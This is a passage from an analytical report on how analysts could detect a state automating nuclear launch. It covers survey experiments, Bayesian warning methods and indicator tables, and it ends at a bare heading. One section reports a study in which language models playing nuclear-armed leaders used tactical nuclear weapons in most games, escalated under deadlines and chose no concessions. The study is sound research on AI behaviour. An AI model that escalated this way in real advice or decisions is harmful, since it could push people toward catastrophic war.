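| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | About 9 points higher |
| Belief that Russia might launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the 2023 survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. But support for defying Putin only ranged from 42 to 47 per cent, depending on the version. Among the MPs, a nine-point difference is about ten people.

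The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not a computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz reported in an earlier draft that the same MPs had put it at 34.3 per cent after a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from making the threat explicit rather than from automating it.

Oddly, the MPs were more willing to back down when a computer was in charge, even though they found the threat no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that voters would more easily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented danger. The experiment tested neither explanation.

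The experiment gives some reason to think that a leader could gain from automating a threat, but it is poor evidence of how much. People who answer a survey risk nothing, and few MPs are nuclear experts. Participants also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, while a real government would probably have to decide without knowing whether it was. That uncertainty is the main obstacle to a real threat of this kind. The experiment also covers only one country and one crisis, and its results differ between the public and the MPs.

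### Announced or secret

A state that automates nuclear launch to coerce others has to tell them, because a threat works only if its targets know about it. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) recalls the scene in the film *Dr. Strangelove* where the president's adviser complains to the Soviet ambassador that a doomsday machine is pointless if it is kept secret. The state might announce its system through a speech, a private message or a public test. It would probably do so during a crisis, when other governments would have little time to check the claim.

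A state that automates launch only to ensure retaliation can keep the system secret, because it would work just as well after an attack if nobody knew about it. The government might still reveal it, since it would deter an enemy better if the enemy knew. Secrecy also helps protect the system, because an enemy who learns how it recognises an attack can look for ways to fool it.

A state that has not announced automated launch is probably not using it to coerce anyone, although it could have made a threat privately. Its silence is almost no evidence of whether it has automated retaliation. Observers who suspect automated retaliation should look at what the state has been building over several years. If they suspect coercion, they should pay more attention to what its leaders say in a crisis.

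A state's announcement that it has automated nuclear launch is also weak evidence that it has done so. If automation makes threats more effective, a state can gain by falsely claiming to have automated, without taking on the danger of doing it. It is unlikely to let outsiders check the claim by inspecting the source code. Schwartz and Horowitz think that a public claim carries some weight because a leader caught lying would find it harder to make the same threat again. Intercepted messages or human sources might also reveal the truth. But a government may back down even if it thinks the claim is probably a bluff.

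### Why leaders may refuse

The strongest reason to expect restraint is that leaders dislike giving up power. A commentary in AI Frontiers calls nuclear use the most important decision of a leader's life and argues that no politician would hand it to a machine. An elected leader who proposed this could expect a career-ending public outcry. Authoritarian leaders guard their authority even more closely. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

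Armed forces may also have little use for AI in nuclear launch. In conventional war, AI helps them find and strike thousands of moving targets. But nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners choose most of them in advance.

The argument from authority is convincing for a system that would overrule or replace a living leader, but much weaker for one that acts after his death, because he gives up nothing he could still use. Soviet leaders also held power tightly, yet they built Perimeter. They never adopted its fully automatic mode, which suggests that even leaders who fear decapitation may want a person somewhere in the chain. The Chinese requests are weaker evidence, since a government is unlikely to publish its plans for secret nuclear command software.

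A state may also not need to automate launch if enough of its weapons can survive a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz consider stronger second-strike forces the surest protection for nuclear-armed states. Lowther and McGiffin objected that relying on such forces would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But an automated launch would not save those people, because the enemy's missiles would already be in flight.

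This reasoning applies best to states with large arsenals and submarines at sea. A state with a few vulnerable missiles cannot be as confident that they would survive a first strike. Even a state with secure forces may still want to frighten others away from a war it is losing.

Even some advocates of AI in nuclear planning reject automated launch. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants AI to predict how an enemy would react to different attacks. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that estimates a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam if the United States destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. Commanders would use the estimate as decision support, alongside other inputs, and people would keep the authority to decide. The estimate's value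 would depend on how well the model can predict an enemy's reactions in a nuclear crisis.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side declared an intended action and chose its actual one without seeing the other side's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

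At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the less powerful kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The only exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. In 76 per cent of the games, a model at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. AI Frontiers misleadingly describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. That figure counts games rather than decisions, and most games lasted many turns.

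GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because different scenarios had different deadlines. The result is still worrying for anyone who might consult such a model under launch on warning, when a deadline is unavoidable. A model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might give very different advice with minutes left.

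The games also give reason to doubt that nuclear threats make an opponent back down. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. An automated threat meant to frighten an opponent might therefore provoke them instead, if they were relying on advice from a model like these.

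The rules probably encouraged some of this aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The models also played characters loosely based on Cold War leaders, one of whom had a high tolerance for risk. No humans played the same games, so the study can't show whether people would have done better. But Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

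The study offers very little evidence about how an automated launch system would behave. The models had no radar data to interpret and no false alarms to catch, and Perimeter, the nearest real precedent, worked by fixed rules. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results are more relevant to the kind of planning aid that Peters wants. An observer who learned that a nuclear staff was using a language model to predict an enemy's reactions would want to know which model it was and whether anyone had tested it under a deadline.

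## How do separate indicators add up to a warning?

Suppose an analyst already has reason to worry about a state whose leader fears a decapitation strike and has purged his missile commanders. Over the next year she finds an article, a contract and a staffing change. Each might mean that the state has automated nuclear launch, but probably has a more ordinary explanation. She has to decide how much each finding should change her estimate, and how likely automated launch must be before she warns anyone.

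Counting indicators will not produce a warning. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) says that ticking items off an indicator list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. She notes that even a country mobilising for a major war does only a small fraction of the things on a thorough list, and that the best intelligence services notice only some of those. A real danger may therefore produce only a few ticks, and many ticks may come from things that happen all the time.

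### The method step by step

Grabo's book and later training material describe much the same method. Put together, it has six steps:

1. State the rival explanations.
2. List what an observer should see, or not see, if each one were true.
3. Rate how well each item separates the explanations.
4. Collect evidence and record when each event happened.
5. Update the probability of each explanation.
6. Report when the probability reaches a level that analysts and policymakers agreed beforehand.

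The rival explanations come first because analysts otherwise look for support for the one they already favour. Richards Heuer of the CIA explains in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999) that they nearly always find it, since most evidence fits several explanations. Historians often criticise RYaN, the KGB's 1980s programme to spot preparations for a Western nuclear attack, for this. Signs of automated launch could mean that the state has removed human authorisation, that it has bought better decision support and kept people in charge, or that it wants others to believe it has automated. Heuer would keep considering the third explanation even without evidence for it, because a competent deception leaves little evidence.

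Analysts can list what each explanation predicts by drawing on what states have always had to do before a war, the particular state's doctrine and its behaviour in a recent crisis. Grabo thought that no amount of theory could replace a real crisis. American analysts, for example, used the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia to refine their lists for the Soviet Union and its allies. They have no such crisis to draw on for automated launch, so a list for it has to rely on logic, doctrine and what outsiders know about Perimeter.

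*Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides from Pherson Associates, the company of Heuer's co-author Randolph Pherson, says a good indicator should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Reliability requires concrete definitions, because two analysts may disagree about whether a change in a missile unit's routine is "abnormal". Uniqueness is the hardest quality to find in military AI, where almost every purchase or research project has an innocent explanation.

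For collecting evidence, Grabo recommends a chronology above any other tool. It lists each event under the date it happened rather than the date it was reported. A contract, a change of doctrine and a reorganisation might become public months apart and seem unrelated, but a chronology could show that they happened in the same fortnight, which would suggest a single decision behind them.

The last step matters because an analyst's conclusion warns nobody until it is shared. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers, describes warning as an explicit communication meant to prompt a response. Pherson Associates illustrate an agreed warning level with a line across a chart of a country's foreign currency reserves in the early 1990s. Agreeing on the level early makes it harder to change when the news is unwelcome.

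### Which evidence is worth having

Diagnosticity is how well an indicator separates one explanation from its rivals. Heuer gives the example of a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but helps little in deciding which illness it is. A missile force's large order for AI chips is similarly ambiguous, because the force might want them for automated launch, better early warning or maintenance schedules.

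The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an item of evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If an article on launching missiles without crews had a 40 per cent chance of appearing in a state that had automated launch and a 10 per cent chance in one that had not, the ratio would be 4. An item with a ratio of 1 is useless as evidence, and one with a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis.

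Pherson Associates teach a quick way to find useless indicators. Analysts list the scenarios across the top of a table and the indicators down the side, then rate how likely each indicator is to appear in each scenario. They move the most diagnostic indicators to the top and drop those with few "unlikely" ratings. An indicator that is likely in every scenario doesn't help analysts tell the scenarios apart, even if it looks alarming.

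Heuer's technique, usually called ACH, also uses a table. The analyst marks each item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is a sensible guard against favouritism, but it doesn't account for how common each explanation was to begin with.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, 25 of whom had learned it. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke. About a third of each group chose the right tribe. The training did help the ACH group pay more attention to how well each fact distinguished between the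 tribes, but only 3 of them used the population shares, compared with 13 in the other group. Ignoring the base rate, which is how common something is before considering the specific evidence, could be a very large mistake when assessing an event as rare as automated launch.

### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 2 per cent is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is then a multiplication:

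odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Before seeing any evidence, the analyst thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the state has removed human authorisation from nuclear launch. She then finds:

- an engineer's article about launching missiles without crews, with a likelihood ratio of 4;
- a contract for unattended equipment at a command post, with a ratio of 3;
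- a cut in the number of launch officers in training, with a ratio of 2.

If the three items are independent, the new odds are 1/49 × 4 × 3 × 2, or 24 to 49. She converts these odds to a probability by dividing 24 by 24 + 49, which gives about 33 per cent. Together, the three weak items have raised the probability from one in fifty to about one in three, but the innocent explanation is still more likely.

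Suppose the engineer works for the company that won the contract. The article and the contract both describe a product the company wants to sell, and if the company is exaggerating, both are misleading. Multiplying 4 by 3 therefore counts some of the same evidence twice. If the two items together multiply the odds by only 5, the odds are 1/49 × 5 × 2, or 10 to 49, and the probability is about 17 per cent, about half what it was when the items were treated as independent.

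This kind of double counting is an easy mistake to make. Grabo complained that in a crisis analysts receive large numbers of situation reports that repeat data from two days before. The problem may be worse with public material, because one press release can lead to a dozen news stories.

The analyst also looks for an exercise in which launch orders passed without crews. She thinks she would find one with probability 0.6 if the state had automated launch, and 0.1 if it had not. She searches competently and finds none. The likelihood ratio for this result is (1 − 0.6) divided by (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44. Multiplying the earlier odds of 10/49 by this ratio lowers them to about 0.09, which is a probability of about 8 per cent.

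### How much silence is worth

The fall to 8 per cent depends on her belief that she would probably have seen the exercise. If the state hides its exercises well and her chance of seeing one was 0.3, the ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.9, or 0.78, and the probability falls only to about 14 per cent. If nobody searched, the ratio is 1 and the probability does not change.

Intelligence services have often overestimated what they would see. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and the equipment for whole missile regiments to Cuba, and no rumour of the movement reached the West from inside the country. According to Grabo, the Americans noticed something unusual only because the force travelled by ship. A year earlier, they had thought their sources in East Berlin were their best in the communist world and expected a leak before any drastic move, but the closing of the Berlin border surprised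 them almost completely. A software change inside a command post would be much easier to hide than either operation.

Heuer suggests asking why expected evidence is missing. It may not exist, it may be hard to observe, someone may be concealing it, or nobody may have looked. Grabo worried that analysts using probabilities would neglect missing evidence altogether, since they tend to update when a report arrives, and there is usually no report when nothing happens. Setting a date for each search would help, because analysts would then have a result to record even if they found nothing.

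### The rule in two real crises

Grabo reports that researchers later applied Bayes' rule to the evidence from two Cold War crises. By mid-November 1950, the rule gave odds of 3 to 1 that China would intervene in the Korean War, at a time when many American officials were convinced it would stay out. In mid-September 1962, the rule gave odds of more than 3 to 1 against there being Soviet missiles in Cuba. The odds were even by the end of the first week of October, a week before the Americans discovered the missiles. The evidence from those three weeks therefore had a combined likelihood ratio of more than 3.

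The Cuban result is more instructive for nuclear automation. The rule never made the missiles seem likely, but the rapid rise in the odds might have justified a closer look. An analyst should track whether her estimate is rising or falling, as well as how high it is.

Neither exercise proves that the rule would have helped at the time. Researchers who rework an old crisis know which reports turned out to matter, and can easily leave out the false leads analysts faced. Grabo also thought that the most thorough analysts in 1950 would have reached odds as high as 5 to 1 without any formula. She repeats a warning that analysts who dislike the answer can lower their ratios until it feels right. Writing down each ratio before the evidence arrives would make this harder.

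### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator appears before a state crosses a threshold, and a lagging indicator appears afterwards. Research on unattended command posts would be a leading indicator of automated launch, and the disbanding of launch crews would probably be a lagging one. Leading indicators give more time to respond but are usually weaker evidence, because states abandon many projects before completing them. A lagging indicator may appear too late for anyone to prevent the change.

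American agencies once sorted their indicator lists into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs of war, but mostly gave this up because the timing varied so much. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May. In 1956, the Soviet Union made all its preparations to suppress the Hungarian revolt within a few days. Software can change overnight, so its lead times are even less dependable.

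A leading indicator is also of little use if observers learn of it late or don't believe it. Order-of-battle analysts, who keep track of foreign military units, took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. After that, they rarely took more than two months to accept that another had arrived. Grabo thinks analysts resisted the early evidence because it was new rather than because it was weak. Evidence of automated launch would also be new, so it might meet the same resistance.

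Slides by the consultancy Proactive Worldwide (2019), which draw on Heuer and Pherson's handbook, rank indicators by observability, diagnosticity and timeliness. Few indicators will score well on all three, so a monitoring list needs some early, ambiguous signs to direct the search and some late, clear ones to confirm what they suggest. Late warning can still be valuable. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning succeeds or fails by degrees. If other governments learned of an automated launch system a month after someone switched it on, they would be too late to prevent its activation but could still avoid triggering a launch in the next crisis.

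### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a service reviews all nine nuclear-armed states every quarter. When nothing is wrong, each review has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false alarm. Each state has a 1 per cent chance per year of crossing the threshold, and the service catches 80 per cent of crossings. These numbers are also illustrative.

- False alarms: 9 states × 4 reviews × 0.05 = 1.8 a year.
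- True alarms: 9 states × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.072 a year, or about one every fourteen years.
- Share of alarms that are true: 0.072 ÷ (0.072 + 1.8) = about 4 per cent.

Because real crossings are so rare, reviews with a 5 per cent error rate would produce 25 false alarms for every true one. A minister who hears that error rate might wrongly assume that an alarm is 95 per cent likely to be right.

Even if the service caught every crossing, the share of alarms that are true would rise only to about 5 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent instead would raise the share to 29 per cent. The service could get most of this improvement by sending every alarm to a second team with different sources. If that team confirmed 90 per cent of the true alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones, about 26 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be true, but the service would catch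 72 per cent of crossings instead of 80. The second team's judgement would have to be independent of the first team's.

The same arithmetic makes a service's overall record a poor guide to its skill. Grabo estimated that things are fairly normal about 95 per cent of the time, so a service with no information could report every day that all was normal and usually be right.

### Where to set the alarm level

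An alarm level should depend on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the harm that a response would have prevented, and *F* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile when the expected harm from doing nothing is greater than the expected cost of a needless response:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

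The level differs for each response, because both costs do. With illustrative costs, a government might arrive at levels like these:

| Response | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Respond above |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more information | 99 times | 1% |
| Ask the other government privately | 19 times | 5% |
| Accuse it publicly | 3 times | 25% |
| Put one's own nuclear forces on alert | One-ninth | 90% |

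The analyst's estimate of 8 per cent would justify collecting more information and asking a question in private, but not making a public accusation. A nuclear alert requires by far the highest estimate, because a mistaken one could cause the war it was meant to deter. Collecting more information is worthwhile even at her starting estimate of 2 per cent, so a government should do it without waiting for an alarm.

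In Grabo's experience, policymakers were most receptive to early, tenuous warnings when they could take a low-risk preliminary step, such as a diplomatic initiative, and less receptive when they had to move forces or call up reservists. False alarms can also become more harmful as they accumulate, because officials who have sat through several may ignore the next warning.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for advances in AI generally. Governments would draw up contingency plans and decide in advance which observable developments should make them reconsider their assumptions. One example is an AI system completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks.

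Analysts also have to word their estimate so that readers understand it. Sherman Kent, who oversaw American intelligence estimates, found that even colleagues who had written estimates together understood words like "probable" and "unlikely" quite differently. Grabo reproduces a scale meant to fix their meanings, in which "improbable" covers 10 to 40 per cent and "near impossibility" covers 1 to 10 per cent. On this scale, 33 per cent and 17 per cent would both be improbable, and 8 per cent would be a near impossibility. Few ministers would ask another government about its nuclear command system if their analysts had called the danger a near impossibility. Analysts would do better to give the number and describe the consequences if the danger is real.

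### Are the probabilities only guesses?

There are no past cases on record, so neither the 2 per cent in the example nor the likelihood ratios come from counting them. Grabo warned that statistical techniques can make data "seem more accurate than they really were". *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) identifies two obstacles to predicting geopolitical events with AI, and both also apply to human analysts. The events are rare, so there are few data to learn from, and they often depend on individual leaders whose intentions are hard to discover. Automated launch is an extreme case of both, since a single leader might decide on it in secret.

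The table below repeats the example with different starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | Three independent items | Two items share a source | Expected exercise also missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 2% | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 33% |

In the last column, the starting guess determines whether the government should do little more than keep watching or make a public accusation. Analysts who start at 0.2 and 10 per cent can't settle their disagreement with the evidence, but they can see from the calculation that they disagree about the starting point.

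History limits the guess to some extent. The nine nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for roughly 500 years combined. A common way to estimate the rate of an event that has never happened is to count one imaginary case, which here gives a yearly chance of about 0.2 per cent for each state. The 1 per cent in the false-alarm example is five times as high. Anyone using it as a real estimate would have to argue that AI has made automation much easier or more tempting, or that the historical record is missing a secret system.

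Analysts can't avoid the problem by declining to estimate. Batchelder observes in *Combating Surprise* that policymakers will ask for a prediction no matter how hard surprise is to detect. An analyst who answers that automation "cannot be ruled out" has still made a judgement, but nobody can tell what it is or check it later.

A better reply, from forecasting research, is that people can learn whose guesses deserve trust. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for many events, and the organisers compare these with what happens. Events that a good forecaster rates at 20 per cent should occur about one time in five. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, and *Collaborative Intelligence* urges the agencies to build on it. But tournaments need questions with clear answers within a reasonable time,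 and Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, notes that there is little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts more than ten years ahead.

### Breaking up the large question

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and others have proposed combining long-range scenarios with short-term forecasts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried this in a project called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) illustrates the approach with three scenarios for how technology and US-China tensions might develop over five years. Foretell asked a crowd of forecasters about near-term events and measurable trends relevant to such scenarios. The researchers then compared these forecasts with projections from past data. If the crowd expected a trend to depart from its past course, that suggested which scenario was becoming more likely.

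CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* reports that the crowd did better than the projections on the first 16 trend questions to be resolved. But some questions still accepted forecasts during the period they covered, so a few forecasters may have seen part of the answer. Sixteen questions is also a very small sample, and none of them could test whether the scenarios themselves were right.

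In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a government-supported programme at the University of Maryland meant to give early warning about science and technology (Russell 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). The research organisation RAND took over the platform in 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. That programme has now ended, after several thousand people had contributed forecasts, and RAND keeps the site as a read-only archive. Its end removes one way to build a forecasting record, which the field badly needs. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters of advanced AI still have too few settled predictions to tell how well calibrated they are.

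An intelligence service could still use the approach internally. It can't wait ten years to learn whether a state will automate nuclear launch, but it could ask its analysts whether the state will publish a doctrine mentioning automatic retaliation by next December, or close a school for launch officers within two years. Comparing their answers with what happened would show which analysts forecast well, and they might not be the specialists. Adam Russell, who led INFER, said in Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom and Foresight of the Crowd* that expertise is a poor predictor of being right. Grabo had noticed that longtime China specialists most strongly resisted the idea that China would enter the Korean War, and that Soviet experts were the least willing to believe that Moscow would put missiles in Cuba.

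An analyst must still judge what the answers to short-term questions imply. For example, if forecasters correctly predict that a school for launch officers will close, the analyst must estimate how much more likely the closure would be in a state that had automated launch than in one that was merging two schools to save money. This estimate, called a likelihood ratio, cannot be scored in a forecasting tournament until there are cases of automated launch to compare.

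## Which indicators would reveal automated nuclear command, and what do they show today?

To automate a nuclear launch, a state has to replace or bypass every person who could stop one. The American procedure includes many such people. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a two-person rule, electronic locks, crews who check each order against sealed codes they already hold, and a division of knowledge that keeps anyone from completing the critical steps alone. The designers meant the locks to slow the process so that people could still intervene.

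A machine that launched nuclear weapons by itself would need to hold the launch codes, authenticate its own order and do the work of both operators. Building it would probably leave traces, such as contracts, rewritten manuals and crews with fewer duties. But replacing old equipment leaves similar traces, and the United States, Russia and China are all modernising their nuclear forces. Observers therefore need to identify the traces a state would leave only if it were removing people from the launch process.

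### The indicators

The table rates each indicator by how well it distinguishes automated launch from ordinary modernisation. The ratings are judgements and range from weak (a likelihood ratio close to 1) to nearly decisive.

| What an observer would see | By what means | Competing innocent explanation | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contracts for warning, communications, planning or maintenance | Tenders, budgets, company announcements | Routine NC3 modernisation | Weak |
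| A contract for equipment that releases launch orders or codes without an operator | Tenders, leaks, human sources | A training simulator or test rig | Strong |
| Technical articles on AI in nuclear decisions | Journals, conference papers | The authors are describing another country's forces, or warning against the idea | Weak |
| A doctrine or training manual that sets conditions for launch but has no approval step | Published doctrine, freedom-of-information releases, stolen documents | The approval step is in another document, or the manual is a deception | Near decisive if genuine and complete |
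| An exercise in which orders reach the launchers without the usual crews or delays | Intercepted signals, satellite images, tracking of test launches | A staffed backup post sent the orders | Moderate, or strong if no staffed post took part |
| Fewer launch crews | Job advertisements, training schools, unit records | Fewer missiles, or merged units | Weak, or moderate if as many missiles stay on alert |
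| A new link from warning sensors to launch units | Images of antennas and cables, intercepted signals, contracts | Early alerts that let mobile launchers scatter | Moderate, or near decisive if the link carries valid launch orders |
| A move to launch on warning | New satellites and radars, alert drills, doctrine | Leaders want the option of firing before their missiles are lost | Weak |
| A legal change to who may order a launch | Laws, decrees, official statements | Plans for succession, or delegation to officers | Moderate, or near decisive if it gives authority to a machine |

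### Signs of any modernisation

AI contracts are weak evidence of automated nuclear command because AI can do many different jobs in a nuclear force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable at which experts identified eight: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction (sending orders to the weapons). AI could gain launch authority only in decision-making or force direction, and most of its uses even there fall far short of that. Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives the example of the "Black Book", a binder of reference material for a president who has to decide quickly. Putting the same pages on a tablet would bring software into nuclear decision-making without changing who decides.

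Long describes how the tablet might link to other databases, then predict what the president wanted to know, then recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. He thinks each step is potentially reasonable but probably riskier than the one before. The roundtable also warned of "function creep", in which a support tool gradually takes on more sensitive work. An observer should therefore pay more attention to changes in what a contractor's software does than to the original purchase.

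A move to launch on warning is also weak evidence of automated command. American war plans already contain elements of this option, according to Hays, and the president would still make the decision. The shift matters mainly because it gives a state a motive to automate.

Hays also sorts possible uses of AI in NC3 into high, medium and low risk. He rates predictive maintenance and training simulators as low risk, and launch without human authorisation or veto as high risk. His ratings measure how much harm a use could do, not how much it reveals about whether command is automated. For example, he also rates as high risk an AI adviser whose recommendations leaders treat as authoritative in a crisis because they have no time to question them. Such an adviser could be disastrous, but finding one would not show that a state had given a machine the power to launch.

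One of his medium-risk examples would be especially hard to detect. A communications network that rerouted itself during a crisis might accidentally cut out some of the people who were supposed to take part in the decision. This would shift authority without anyone choosing to, and the only earlier sign might be an ordinary contract for a more resilient network.

Automated launch also does not require AI. A state could build something like Perimeter today without buying an advanced chip or hiring a machine-learning engineer, so a search limited to AI would miss it.

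### Signs that are harder to explain

The strongest signs concern the moment at which an order becomes valid. Manuals are valuable evidence because crews need written procedures, and some of these eventually become public. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained under the American freedom of information law. The instruction covers the testing of nuclear weapon systems and treats the reliability of command procedures as measurable, much like that of a missile. A similar document that gave a reliability figure for orders no crew had handled would be close to decisive evidence of automated command, but few governments would release one.

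A new link between sensors and launch units could carry only warnings, or it could carry launch orders. A warning lets mobile launchers leave their garages while their crews wait for orders, whereas a valid launch order sent over the link would need no approval from a command post. The messages would almost certainly be encrypted, but observers might be able to infer their content from how the units respond to a simulated alarm. If the launchers scatter and then wait, they are probably receiving warnings. If they go straight to a countdown with no traffic from a command post, the link may be carrying launch orders.

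Exercises can mislead an observer who watches only the usual crews. The American E-6B Mercury aircraft, with a senior officer and a battle staff of about 20 aboard, can send launch commands to land-based missiles if an attack has disabled the command posts on the ground. A foreign intelligence service that saw a missile respond while its underground crew did nothing might wrongly conclude that a computer had taken over. To identify automated command, the observer has to establish that no staffed post anywhere took part, which is much harder than seeing that one crew did nothing.

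Crew numbers are hard to interpret without the number of missiles on alert. Suppose a state has 100 missiles on alert and 40 crews. If it halves both, it has probably just shrunk its force, but if it halves only the crews, it may have lengthened shifts, moved control to fewer sites or automated some of the work. An observer could then look for new shift patterns or larger control centres before suspecting automation.

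### The SIPRI survey

In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) examines how far the three states have brought AI into their nuclear forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published the survey in February. Her official sources include American nuclear posture reviews, Chinese white papers, an Indian statement on nuclear command and papers the three governments submitted to the United Nations. She also uses technical journals, news reports, company websites and her conversations with Indian officials. Many of the Chinese contracts come from a 2021 CSET study and date from 2020, so they are old for such a fast-moving field.

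Saalman finds that the US government publishes by far the most about AI in its nuclear forces, China's government is a distant second, and India's publishes almost nothing. Technical, media and industry reports cover the three countries more evenly, and she concludes that they are a better basis for comparing what AI does in each.

This is convincing for functions such as guidance or maintenance, because companies advertise products that their governments don't discuss. But companies also have a reason to describe ordinary software as AI. For many systems, Saalman says only that they "may" use AI or have the potential to. Her evidence on India's older French-built Mirage jets, for example, is that France has been adding AI to its own.

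Industry reports are also least informative about launch authority, which depends on law and procedure. Official documents, if accurate, are more useful for determining who may order a nuclear strike.

The table groups the main systems in the survey and adds an assessment of whether each could affect launch authority.

| State | Function and examples | Bearing on launch authority |
|---|---|---|
| China | Guidance and manoeuvring: DF-26 missile, hypersonic glide vehicles | None, because it works after launch |
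| China | Warning: software that combines radars or predicts the path of glide vehicles | Indirect, because it affects what leaders believe |
| China | Decision aids: a machine-learning platform from a supplier to the ground forces, possible aids on H-6N and H-20 bombers | Indirect at most |
| China | Simulation: the AlphaWar wargame, military tests of commercial language models | Indirect, through training and planning |
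| China | Satellite imagery: Jilin-1, Taijing-4 03 | None, though it may help find an enemy's forces |
| China | Uncrewed craft: GJ-11 aircraft, JARI surface vessel, underwater vehicles | None unless they carry nuclear weapons |
| India | Missile production: Agni and Prithvi | None |
| India | Image processing on Rafale jets, management systems on warships | None |
| India | Pattern recognition and language models | Speculative, as any nuclear use would be in the future |
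| India | Uncrewed craft: Ghatak aircraft, underwater vehicles | None, as no nuclear mission is defined |
| United States | Communications: Air Force terminals and radios for NC3 | Indirect, because it affects whether an order arrives |
| United States | Maintenance and planning: B-52H bomber, F-35 fighter | None |
| United States | Weapons research and stockpile care at the national laboratories | None |
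| United States | AI pilots: X-62 test aircraft, XQ-58A drone | None unless they carry nuclear weapons |

Most of these systems are used before a leader decides or after an order goes out. The warning software and decision aids come closest to the decision itself. The buyer also matters. China's land-based nuclear missiles belong to the Rocket Force, so a ground-forces contract with a supplier of decision-making software is very weak evidence about how those missiles are commanded. The American missiles themselves are even further from automated launch. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the submarine-launched Trident and noted that the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt as an AI system would.

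### China

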